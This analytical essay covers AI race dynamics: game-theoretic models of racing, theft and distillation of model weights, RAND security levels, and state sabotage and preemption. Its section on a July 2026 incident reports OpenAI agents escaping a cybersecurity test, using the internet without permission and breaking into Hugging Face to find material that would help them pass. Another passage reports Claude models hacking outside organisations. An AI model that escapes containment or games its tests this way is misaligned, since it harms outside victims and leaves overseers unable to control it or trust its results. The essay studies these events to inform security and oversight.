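In that model, the highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They consider two states racing for a dangerous military technology. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 wins is:

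e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains little even for close rivals, and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble. Having no state know any capability, even its own, is still at least as safe as private information.

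Emery-Xu and colleagues give Cold War examples of both hidden and public progress. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but did not back up the claim. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public and showed a narrow Soviet lead. The United States had not been hurrying its satellite programme, but it put a satellite into orbit four months later. These cases fit the model, but they were also struggles over prestige, so they are weak evidence that information alone made the difference.

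Emery-Xu and colleagues think that states that expect rapid progress probably also believe that small leads will decide the race. They cite the history of the atomic bomb, in which American, German and Soviet scientists published important results on nuclear fission while the prospects of a weapon were uncertain, and secrecy and spending rose once success looked close. If AI developers think the same way, faster progress makes it more dangerous for them to know how close their rivals are.

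But a small lead need not be decisive, even when progress is fast. So far, the top place on Epoch's index has changed hands often. That could change if automated research lets one developer gain a permanent lead, and developers may act on the belief that it will, even if they are wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can itself increase the risk.

### Warnings that start a chase

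A developer can also reveal its position without meaning to. When it warns about a dangerous capability, defenders learn what to fix, and rivals learn that someone has probably made progress. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview informed both groups, though Anthropic also published benchmark results. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

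Ding's model isolates the indirect signal by assuming that a warning proves the danger and reveals nothing else. The danger gives the rival a reason not to speed up, but the rival may do so anyway if it thinks the sender is probably ahead and close enough to catch. Advanced developers lose the most from being chased, so they keep quiet more often than others. Rivals know this, so they infer less progress from a warning than they otherwise would.

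Rewarding developers for warnings can make their rivals speed up. Over part of the range in Ding's model, doubling the total benefit of reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up in response four times as often. Using a confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce the chance that each public warning has this effect.

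Secrecy is still not safer in general. If a developer's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when doing so prevents more risk than the resulting chase adds, so voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident. Outside rewards remove that guarantee, because a developer might warn for the money even when the chase adds more risk than the warning prevents.

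### Position, speed and compliance

The models' results conflict less than they seem to, because developers observe different things in each. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, teams learn how capable their rivals are but never see how careful they are being. Teams also choose only once, so nobody can reward restraint or respond to cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, developers learn whether a rival has slowed down and can then change course.

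In Armstrong's model, two teams that know they are equally capable both abandon safety if their enmity is 1. Disaster is then certain, and each gets nothing. If both chose full safety, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. They would agree to this, but either could then win for certain by secretly cutting its safety a little. Knowing each other's capabilities doesn't solve that problem, but seeing each other's safety choices in time to respond could. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the study of races in which agreements are possible to later work.

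The effect of revealing a developer's speed depends on whether developers have agreed on a pace. If they have, rivals can check whether it is complying. Without an agreement, news that a developer has doubled its speed mainly means that it will soon be further ahead, or will soon catch up. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before gave rivals a reason to hurry, and there was no agreed limit to which they could hold Anthropic.

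Revealing that a developer has complied with a capability limit is therefore safer than revealing its position in the race, but the two are hard to separate. If rivals learn that a developer has stayed below a limit, they also learn roughly how capable its AI could be at most. Still, an assessor could confirm compliance without publishing scores or research methods, so rivals would learn less about how close the race is. METR's reluctance to compare companies keeps their positions private, but METR would have to name any company that broke a limit.

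News of a developer's progress also has to arrive quickly. METR's February to March assessment was nine weeks old on publication. A developer improving by 14 points a year on Epoch's index could have gained almost two and a half points in that time, or almost five at twice the pace. A rival deciding whether to keep its side of an agreement would have to guess the size of that gain.

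## What theft of model weights does to a lead

A developer can hide its best model from rivals and still have the weights stolen. Weights are computer files, so a thief who copies them has the whole model, and the developer may not notice because it still has its own copy. If the thief works for a competitor or a rival government, a lead that took a year to build can disappear at once. The developer may even keep taking extra time for safety work because it believes it is still ahead.

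### What a thief gains and still lacks

Model weights are an attractive target because they hold the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into training, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). To run a stolen model, a thief needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND gives a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). At that rate, $78 million would pay for a stolen model to write more than 11 trillion words.

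The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Many safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, so a thief who copies only the weights can run the model without them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document, Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which is open only to invited organisations. Fable 5 has filters that block more requests, but anyone who stole its weights would also have the restricted model because the weights are identical.

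Unauthorised access to a model is less serious if the weights are not stolen, because the developer can end the access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work in 2026. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the weights had been stolen.

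A thief might also take a model that outsiders have never seen. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data.

A model's weights do not include the means to build its successor. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights from the methods and design knowledge that make AI models better. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while stolen methods can improve many generations of models if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply them. Weights reveal some of the methods behind them, but the thief still has to discover or steal the rest.

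Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief that steals the weights but is 18 months behind on methods needs nearly five times as much computing power as the victim to train an equally good model. If it has only a fifth of the victim's computing power, it has about 1/24 of what it needs.

How much computing power a thief needs depends on what they want to do with the stolen weights. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few answers, which cost very little to produce. A government that wants to run thousands of copies of the model as researchers needs data centres. A thief who can't afford data centres can therefore be very dangerous without being a serious competitor.

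### How much of the lead is left

Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead when a rival steals its newest model. If the model doesn't help the rival's own research, the theft has no lasting effect on the race. The gap is zero on the day of the theft and grows as the leader improves. After 12 months the rival's own models are as good as the stolen one, and it is 12 months behind again. But a rival that can steal a new model every three months is never more than three months behind.

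If the stolen model speeds up the rival's research, part of the gain is permanent. Let L be the lead in months and s the factor by which the rival's research speeds up. The rival then needs L/s months, instead of L, to build a model as good as the one it stole, so:

lead that remains = L / s

A model that makes research one and a half times as fast reduces a 12-month lead to eight months, and one that makes it four times as fast reduces the lead to three. (This assumes that the rival can then progress as quickly as the leader did from the same point.)

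If the stolen model can do nearly all the research by itself, the leader loses almost all of its original lead and has to rely on its greater computing power. Suppose the leader needs eight months at full speed to get from that model to a decisive one, and the rival would have needed 18 months to build an equivalent of the stolen model without the theft. The table shows how many months the rival needs to reach a decisive model, and how many months the leader could pause and still finish no later than the rival.

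| Rival's research speed, once it has the model | Rival finishes, no theft | Rival finishes, theft | Leader's spare time, no theft | Leader's spare time, theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the leader's | 58 months | 40 months | 50 months | 32 months |
| Half the leader's | 34 months | 16 months | 26 months | 8 months |
| The same as the leader's | 26 months | 8 months | 18 months | none |

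The theft always takes 18 months off the lead, a loss that only a leader with far more computing power can withstand. The leader probably knows only roughly how fast its rival would be, so it may act as if the bottom row of the table applied to it even when the top row does. If every stage went twice as fast, all the times in the table would halve.

### RAND's five levels

RAND sets security levels for model weights according to which attackers each level would probably stop. It interviewed 32 experts to help decide what each level requires.

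| Level | Attacks that the protection should probably stop | Examples of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups making little effort |
| 3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
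| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The same states, when they make the greatest possible effort |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice applied thoroughly. At level 3, few people can access the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. Level 4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how quickly data can leave.

The step from level 4 to level 5 is larger than it may look. Level 4 has to stop "standard" operations, which a leading cyber power can carry out more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 has to stop the few operations that matter most to that power. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the attackers behind these operations as having "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art".

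In early December 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against a state like China. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

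That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic's own account is not much more reassuring. According to Faisal, the company said in August that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It described sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could stop them. RAND's level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a company that cannot stop sophisticated insiders could well be slightly below that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier developers at roughly level 3, and notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

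The companies' stated goals are higher than this. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 across the industry for models that could greatly help experts create biological weapons, but does not commit to that level itself. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards for models with Critical capability, and the company had already classed Astra as Critical for hacking when the *Financial Times* published its report. If the rating is correct, OpenAI could protect the weights of a model it considered critically dangerous from criminals but not from a determined state.

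Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme to develop the hardware, software, buildings and staff vetting that level 5 would need. The US government and American companies could then adopt that level of security if it becomes strategically important.

### How pace changes the risk of theft

Strong security takes a long time to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection for research methods to require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without government help. They advise companies that might need such protection to start planning now, even if completing it will take years. In 2024, RAND had already called for large investments "starting today". A former member of Anthropic's security team thinks the problem is solvable but gave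 a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

Suppose a company takes 18 months to get from security level 3 to level 4. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the best model improves by 21 points in that period, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At twice the pace, it improves by 42 points. When the company finishes its new defences, the model they protect is far more valuable than the one they were planned for.

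A more valuable model may also attract a stronger attack. A state might mount only a standard operation to steal a good chatbot, but a top-priority one to steal a model that could speed up its weapons research. Level 4 security would then no longer be enough, even though the company's defences had not weakened.

More capable AI models help attackers too. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks autonomously. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* found that every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals, had begun using AI this way. In September 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* recounts.

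Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their software, but AI does much less to speed up building secure facilities or vetting employees. Anthropic has called it "critical that alignment and security mature faster than capabilities advance", and gives this as one reason for supporting coordinated pacing.

Faster progress also helps the victim, because stolen weights go out of date sooner. If the leader is six months ahead, the thief would need six months to build a model as good as the one it stole. If the pace doubles and the capability lead stays the same, the thief would need only three months. It then has to steal twice as often to stay equally close to the leader, and each attempt may expose it.

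However, this protects the leader's competitive position much more than it protects the public. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so just as well after a better model appears. Its hacking ability becomes somewhat less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find.

The advantage also shrinks once models speed up research. METR's estimates for Anthropic (a doubling of the pace, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI) imply that AI speeds up research about 1.8 times. If a thief seven months behind got the same benefit from a stolen model, it would end up about four months behind. It would probably get less, at least at first, because Anthropic has staff who know how to use its models and more computing power than most possible thieves.

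### Distillation as partial copying

A company can copy some of a rival's progress without stealing its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. Researchers regard distillation as a legitimate technique, and the dispute is about companies that use it on a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said it had made their progress significantly faster and cheaper. Anthropic also named Moonshot and DeepSeek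 among the companies accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

The agencies' account is partly inconsistent. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later version, but not for the R1 that made it famous. The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to a larger omission, since the figure covers only the final training run. Analysts estimate that DeepSeek spent well over $500 million on hardware, so distillation was at most one reason for its success.

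Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives some idea of how far distillation can close a gap. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Moonshot released K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and K3 scored about five points below Fable 5 on Epoch's index, so copying from the best public model did not produce an equally good one. But Moonshot probably had time to use the data only in the last stages of training, and no one can say how K3 would have done without it.

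Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In early December, the latest Kimi model was about three months behind, though on a different index. Successful distillation could explain a smaller gap, but so could better Chinese research.

A copy can be dangerous even if it is behind. When Anthropic tested Chinese open-weight models on military tasks, they were less capable than the frontier models but still showed a worrying ability to identify and target adversaries.

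Distillation threatens a lead less than theft does, because the copier gets training material instead of a finished model. The copier still needs a good model of its own, computing power and time. It can also copy only a model it can query, so a developer can prevent distillation, though not theft, by keeping a model private. For models already on the market, the US agencies recommend watching for suspicious use, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers.

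Such defences can fail in unexpected ways. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the security firm Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move a model's written reasoning to other models, which could have made distillation cheaper.

### Whether better security encourages racing

Better security could make a race worse. If the loser can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing does less harm, so both sides have less reason to hurry.

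Suppose that having a decisive model alone is worth 100 to a government, having it at the same time as a rival is worth 40, and not having it is worth nothing. If theft is impossible, the winner is 100 better off than the loser. If the loser has a 50% chance of stealing the model, the winner can expect 70 and the loser 20, a difference of 50. If theft is certain, both get 40 and it makes no difference who wins.

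Gan's model supports the same conclusion. In it, developers race mostly because they are competing for a prize, and they slow down if they all have to publish their findings immediately. Theft is a kind of involuntary publication. It might also calm a suspicious government, which would know from its stolen copy how good the other side's model was and would not have to assume the worst.

This argument fits governments better than companies. A company competes mainly for revenue, and it loses few customers if a foreign intelligence agency steals its model. OpenAI and Anthropic have raced each other with security at around level 3, and the risk of theft does not seem to have discouraged them or their investors.

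Even between governments, theft would have to be quick and reliable to remove the incentive to race. In the example, a 50% chance of theft removes only half of that incentive. A government that might fail to steal the next model still needs to be able to build one.

Weak security now followed by strong security later may be more dangerous than either one throughout. Suppose a company with weak security builds a model that greatly speeds up research. A rival government steals it, and the company's own government then imposes strict security. Both sides now have the same research model, and neither can steal what the other builds next, so winning is again worth the full 100 and neither has a lead that would give it time for caution. If the strict security had been in place before the theft, the leader would still have had time for safety work and negotiation.

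Governments could reassure each other without theft, for instance by letting a rival's experts test a model under supervision. It is hard to prove that the tested model is the best one a government has, but stealing a model doesn't prove that either. Theft also differs from counting a rival's missiles because the thief gains the capability itself as well as information about it.

The case for protecting weights, especially early, seems stronger overall. But a rival's excellent security will not reassure a government that fears permanent defeat, and if that government can no longer steal a model, it may consider sabotage instead.

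### Whether to pause or press on

A leader that expects a theft can stop until its model is secure, or continue and accept the risk. Let L be its lead in months, S the months that the security work takes, and p the probability of theft if it continues. Assume that theft wipes out the lead and that the security work, once finished, always succeeds:

expected lead after a pause = L − S

expected lead without a pause = (1 − p) × L

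A pause to improve security is worthwhile if it is shorter than the lead multiplied by the chance of theft. With a 12-month lead and a 50% chance of theft, the leader should be willing to pause for up to six months. If the pace of progress doubles and the capability lead stays the same, the lead shrinks to six months and the longest worthwhile pause to three. But the buildings and vetting needed for security take as long as before. Faster progress can therefore make a company less willing to stop for security just as its model becomes more valuable to steal.

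By this calculation, current leads almost never justify a pause by one company. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that if either paused, it would immediately fall behind the other. If both paused together, what would matter is their lead over Chinese developers, which might be about seven months. At a 50% risk of theft, that would justify three and a half months of security work, which is probably far too little time to reach level 4.

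Strong security at one company also does little to keep frontier models from thieves if another company's equally good model is easy to steal. If Anthropic reached security level 5 and OpenAI stayed at level 3, a state could steal OpenAI's model instead and get almost the same capabilities.

However, the formula includes only the lead. A company that also cares about what a thief would do with its model should accept a longer pause, because falling behind a careful competitor does less harm to the world than letting a reckless government steal the model. The benefit of pausing longer is again small if the competitor's weights are just as easy to steal.

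A leader that decides to continue has a reason to go even faster. Its advantage lasts only until its model is stolen, and it will want a better one ready by then. Fear of theft also weakens Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model when it is clearly ahead, because clear evidence of a lead is hard to get when a competitor's government may be able to copy the model.

Developers can avoid part of the dilemma by preparing security before they train a model. They can also keep a new model in fewer places, since RAND notes that serving customers online limits how far a developer can isolate its weights. Some security improvements evidently take weeks rather than years, as when OpenAI moved its work on Astra into more secure systems. But rivals have to guess what a model can do for as long as its developer keeps it isolated.

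## How instability spreads between companies and governments

Companies, investors and governments that cannot see a developer's best model have to react to what they hear about it. After a sudden advance, an accident or a break-in at one developer, rivals may hurry their releases, developers may become more secretive, staff and money may move, and governments may step in.

### From one developer to the rest

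On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, which cut the chipmaker's value by almost $600 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". Much of the alarm rested on DeepSeek's incomplete figure of $5.6 million for training costs. DeepSeek had explained what the figure covered a month earlier, but investors sold anyway. (OpenAI's next model came out four days after the crash, though Altman had already announced it, so the shock may not have changed that release.)

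Faster progress leaves rivals less time to check whether a rumoured breakthrough is real. A leading model typically stays on top of Epoch's index for seven weeks, and a developer that takes six weeks to check a rumour has used up most of that time. It may prefer to cut its own testing short in case the rumour is true.

Shocks also encourage secrecy, because companies want to hide advances from rivals who could copy them and accidents from regulators who could investigate. Governments keep secrets too. The White House is not publishing its framework for evaluating frontier models, according to the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. Such limits would make those models harder for outsiders to test. When progress is fast, outsiders already have little time to correct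 a false impression before somebody acts on it.

Staff move between companies more slowly than money does, but the effects last. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, after both of its leaders resigned. Jan Leike strengthened an existing competitor by joining Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever co-founded a new one, Safe Superintelligence. That company has since announced an investment from Nvidia that will greatly increase its computing power, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Faster progress probably makes rivals quicker to hire departing staff after a shock, because the unpublished methods those staff know are worth less six months later.

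Governments usually react last, but they can compel companies to act. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, officials and the industry came to see it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, according to the news story *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May and planned further talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On September 25, just over 24 weeks after Anthropic's announcement, they agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. If the top score on Epoch's index rises 14 points a year, it rises between six and seven points in that time, or 13 at twice the pace. Negotiators moving at that speed will always be discussing a model that newer ones have overtaken.

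### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face to find material that would help them pass it. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release was mainly responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but it took a long time for the right people to learn what had happened. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

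| Date | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent communicating and using the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team responded to an outage that agents had caused, unaware of how far their activity went |
| July 11–12 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked the attack to its own models |
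| July 21 | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |

For nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face went to the police, as Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. The warning signs from May had not reached the leaders who handled the outage on July 5, and OpenAI restarted the tests a few days later. OpenAI has since calculated that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in.

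OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible response to fast-moving agents, because the policy no longer lets them carry on while people investigate.

The companies mostly reacted with caution. OpenAI isolated the main model's weights and delayed some of its training. Anthropic searched for similar escapes and found that several Claude models had hacked three organisations, starting in April or earlier. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff of frontier companies published their statement on pacing.

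Secrecy did not clearly grow either. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while", so outsiders may have learned of this one only because it had a victim outside the company.

An accident at one company may make its rivals more cautious than an advance would, because they learn that their own models could be dangerous. This accident also revealed that OpenAI had a powerful unreleased model, which could have given competitors a reason to hurry. But Anthropic had evidently built models capable of similar escapes, so it probably learned more from the news about the danger than about OpenAI's lead.

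Officials reacted quickly but had little to act on. The White House was monitoring the incident by July 23, according to Revell (2026) in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. The FBI declined to comment, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* Alabama later opened an investigation, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

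No law required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. California and New York require reports only of incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered the incident, but that companies lobbied against that version and the final one did not cover it.

Around the same time, members of Congress introduced two bills that would give the government more control. The Frontier Act would let it suspend work on models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. But legislators have to keep up with the technology. OpenAI was already worried about Astra's hacking abilities before it had finished its report on the July incident.

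The delay in identifying the attacker would have been more dangerous between hostile countries. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, China could easily have blamed the US government. For nine days, the US government could not have explained the attack, because OpenAI could not explain it either.

### Why waiting can look dangerous

A government that fears a rival's AI project can act at once or wait for better information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it hears the rival is close to a decisive capability and gives the report a 30% chance of being true. If the report is true and nobody stops the project, the government loses 100. If it sabotages the project, it loses 15 through retaliation and the risk of war, whether or not the report is true. Sabotage has an 80% chance of working if done today. The government could instead spend three months checking the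 report and sabotage the project only if the report is true, but by then the rival will have hardened its data centres and copied its work elsewhere.

expected loss from acting now = 15 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 21

expected loss from checking first = 0.3 × (15 + chance of failure × 100)

If sabotage would still have a 60% chance of working after three months, checking first has an expected loss of 16.5, so the government should wait. If progress is twice as fast and the chance falls to 40%, the expected loss of checking first rises to 22.5, and the government does better to attack immediately. It would do so even though there is a 70% chance that the report is false and the project poses no such threat.

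A growing gap can cause trouble even when both sides know the facts. The leader may sincerely promise not to abuse its advantage, but the other side would have to rely on that promise later, when the leader is much stronger and has less to fear from breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The two sides can renegotiate as the gap changes if it grows slowly, but if it grows within months, the weaker side may conclude that it will never again be in such a good position to bargain or fight.

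However, it does not always lead to an attack. The United States considered striking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes in their early years but attacked neither.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the vulnerability of AI projects to sabotage can be turned into a source of stability. If a state openly tried to dominate the others through AI, a rival would disable its project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A worried state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Since every state would know this, each should hold back.

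*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that deterrence through the threat of sabotage largely exists already, because sabotage costs little compared with building frontier AI. To keep this deterrence stable, the paper recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and give each other some view of what happens inside them.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a serious weakness. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. To stop a rival's AI development, it would have to strike first, based on what it believes about work inside a data centre. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show that researchers have discovered a better training method. There is also no obvious threshold for attacking, because capability rises gradually and each month's gain may seem too small to justify it.

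Sabotage may also only delay a project, since copies of the weights can survive the loss of a data centre. States that fear sabotage have a reason to hide and scatter their projects. This makes later attacks less likely to work, so rivals are more tempted to attack early, as in the example above. States are also likely to misjudge why a training run failed, since the cause could be sabotage, an ordinary fault or an escaped AI model.

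A supporter could reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A government that sees a one-in-three chance of losing its data centres may still hold back, and a delay of a few months could leave time for talks. This reply is reasonable for a project that takes years and needs huge new buildings, but weak for one that goes from useful to decisive in weeks, because rivals might not notice it until too late.

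### The suicide region

The finance researcher David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that, without a threat of sabotage, states might not hold back even if they thought AI could destroy them all. In his model, two states can deploy AGI, which is safe with probability π and otherwise ruins both. V is the value of safe AGI, S the share of V that goes to the state that comes second, D the cost of ruin to each state, and I the cost of deployment.

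first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same for both states, so it doesn't affect the advantage of going first. Suppose V is 100, π is 80%, D is 500, I is 10 and the winner takes everything. The state that goes first has an expected payoff of −30, and the other has −100. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but if one is going to deploy, each does better by 70 if it goes first rather than second. If D doubles to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −130 and −200, but the difference is still 70.

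Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases in which going first is better than going second but still brings an expected loss. With these numbers, the region covers every V between 12.5 and 137.5. Doubling D raises the upper end to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe makes self-destructive races more common. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that does not strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

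The danger grows if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a state believes that its own AGI would be safe with 80% probability and its rival's with only 70%, its loss from coming second is 150 instead of 100. Going first is then better by 120, and a larger D gives the state more reason to hurry.

Sharing the prize would help, because there would be no advantage in going first if the loser got half of V. In the example, the loser's share would have to be about 48% before states would wait until deployment was good for both of them together. Verifying each other's progress helps while both states are far from AGI, because a state that knows its rival isn't close can take its time. When AGI is close, verification may backfire, since a state that learns it is about to lose could rush out an unsafe system.

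### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models two states developing superintelligence, each of which chooses once whether to race or pause. The pause is temporary, so one state still wins even if both pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C.

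A state's chance of winning depends on its capability and on its choice to race or pause. When technological uncertainty, σ, is 0.1, a racing state beats an equally capable one that pauses 82% of the time. For two equally capable states, the formulas become:

a mutual pause is stable if C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B))/2 − 1

a state pauses even if its rival races if C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1)/2 − 1

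Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, set at 85%, and B is the head start from racing, normally (1 − s)/σ. The first three rows of the table follow from these formulas. The last row is an extension that represents faster progress by doubling the head start without changing the risk.

| Two equally capable states | C needed for a stable mutual pause | C needed to pause alone |
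|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30%, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1, double head start | 2.2 | 53 |

Below the lower figure in each row, both states race. Between the two figures, they are in a coordination game. Above the higher figure, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, where the frontrunner pauses while its rival races. With σ at 0.1, a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning an even contest will pause once C exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival races. The state behind it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up.

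Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than losing to a rival would have a C well above 1.6. But this threshold assumes that a pause removes all the danger. If a pause only reduced the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5%, and a state that raced got the same head start, a mutual pause would require a C of about 2.7.

If the head start doubles, a mutual pause becomes somewhat harder to sustain and pausing alone becomes very unlikely. Faster progress therefore makes an agreement much more important to states that want to avoid a catastrophe.

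### Why the two models disagree

In both models, a catastrophe hurts the winner and the loser alike. The models differ mainly in what happens if a state holds back. In Tan's model, a state either deploys first or lets a rival deploy at the same level of safety, so holding back cannot reduce the danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, both states can pause, and the danger depends on what the winner chose.

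Roussel's results are closer to Tan's when racing gives a big head start, because a state that pauses alone then almost always loses, so its caution hardly reduces the risk. Even with an unlimited head start, however, a mutual pause in Roussel's model stays stable if C is above about 2.3. The suicide region depends on the assumption that the other side will not stop. Tan models a race that is already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. In a RAND model of states that have not yet started racing, they can cooperate if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

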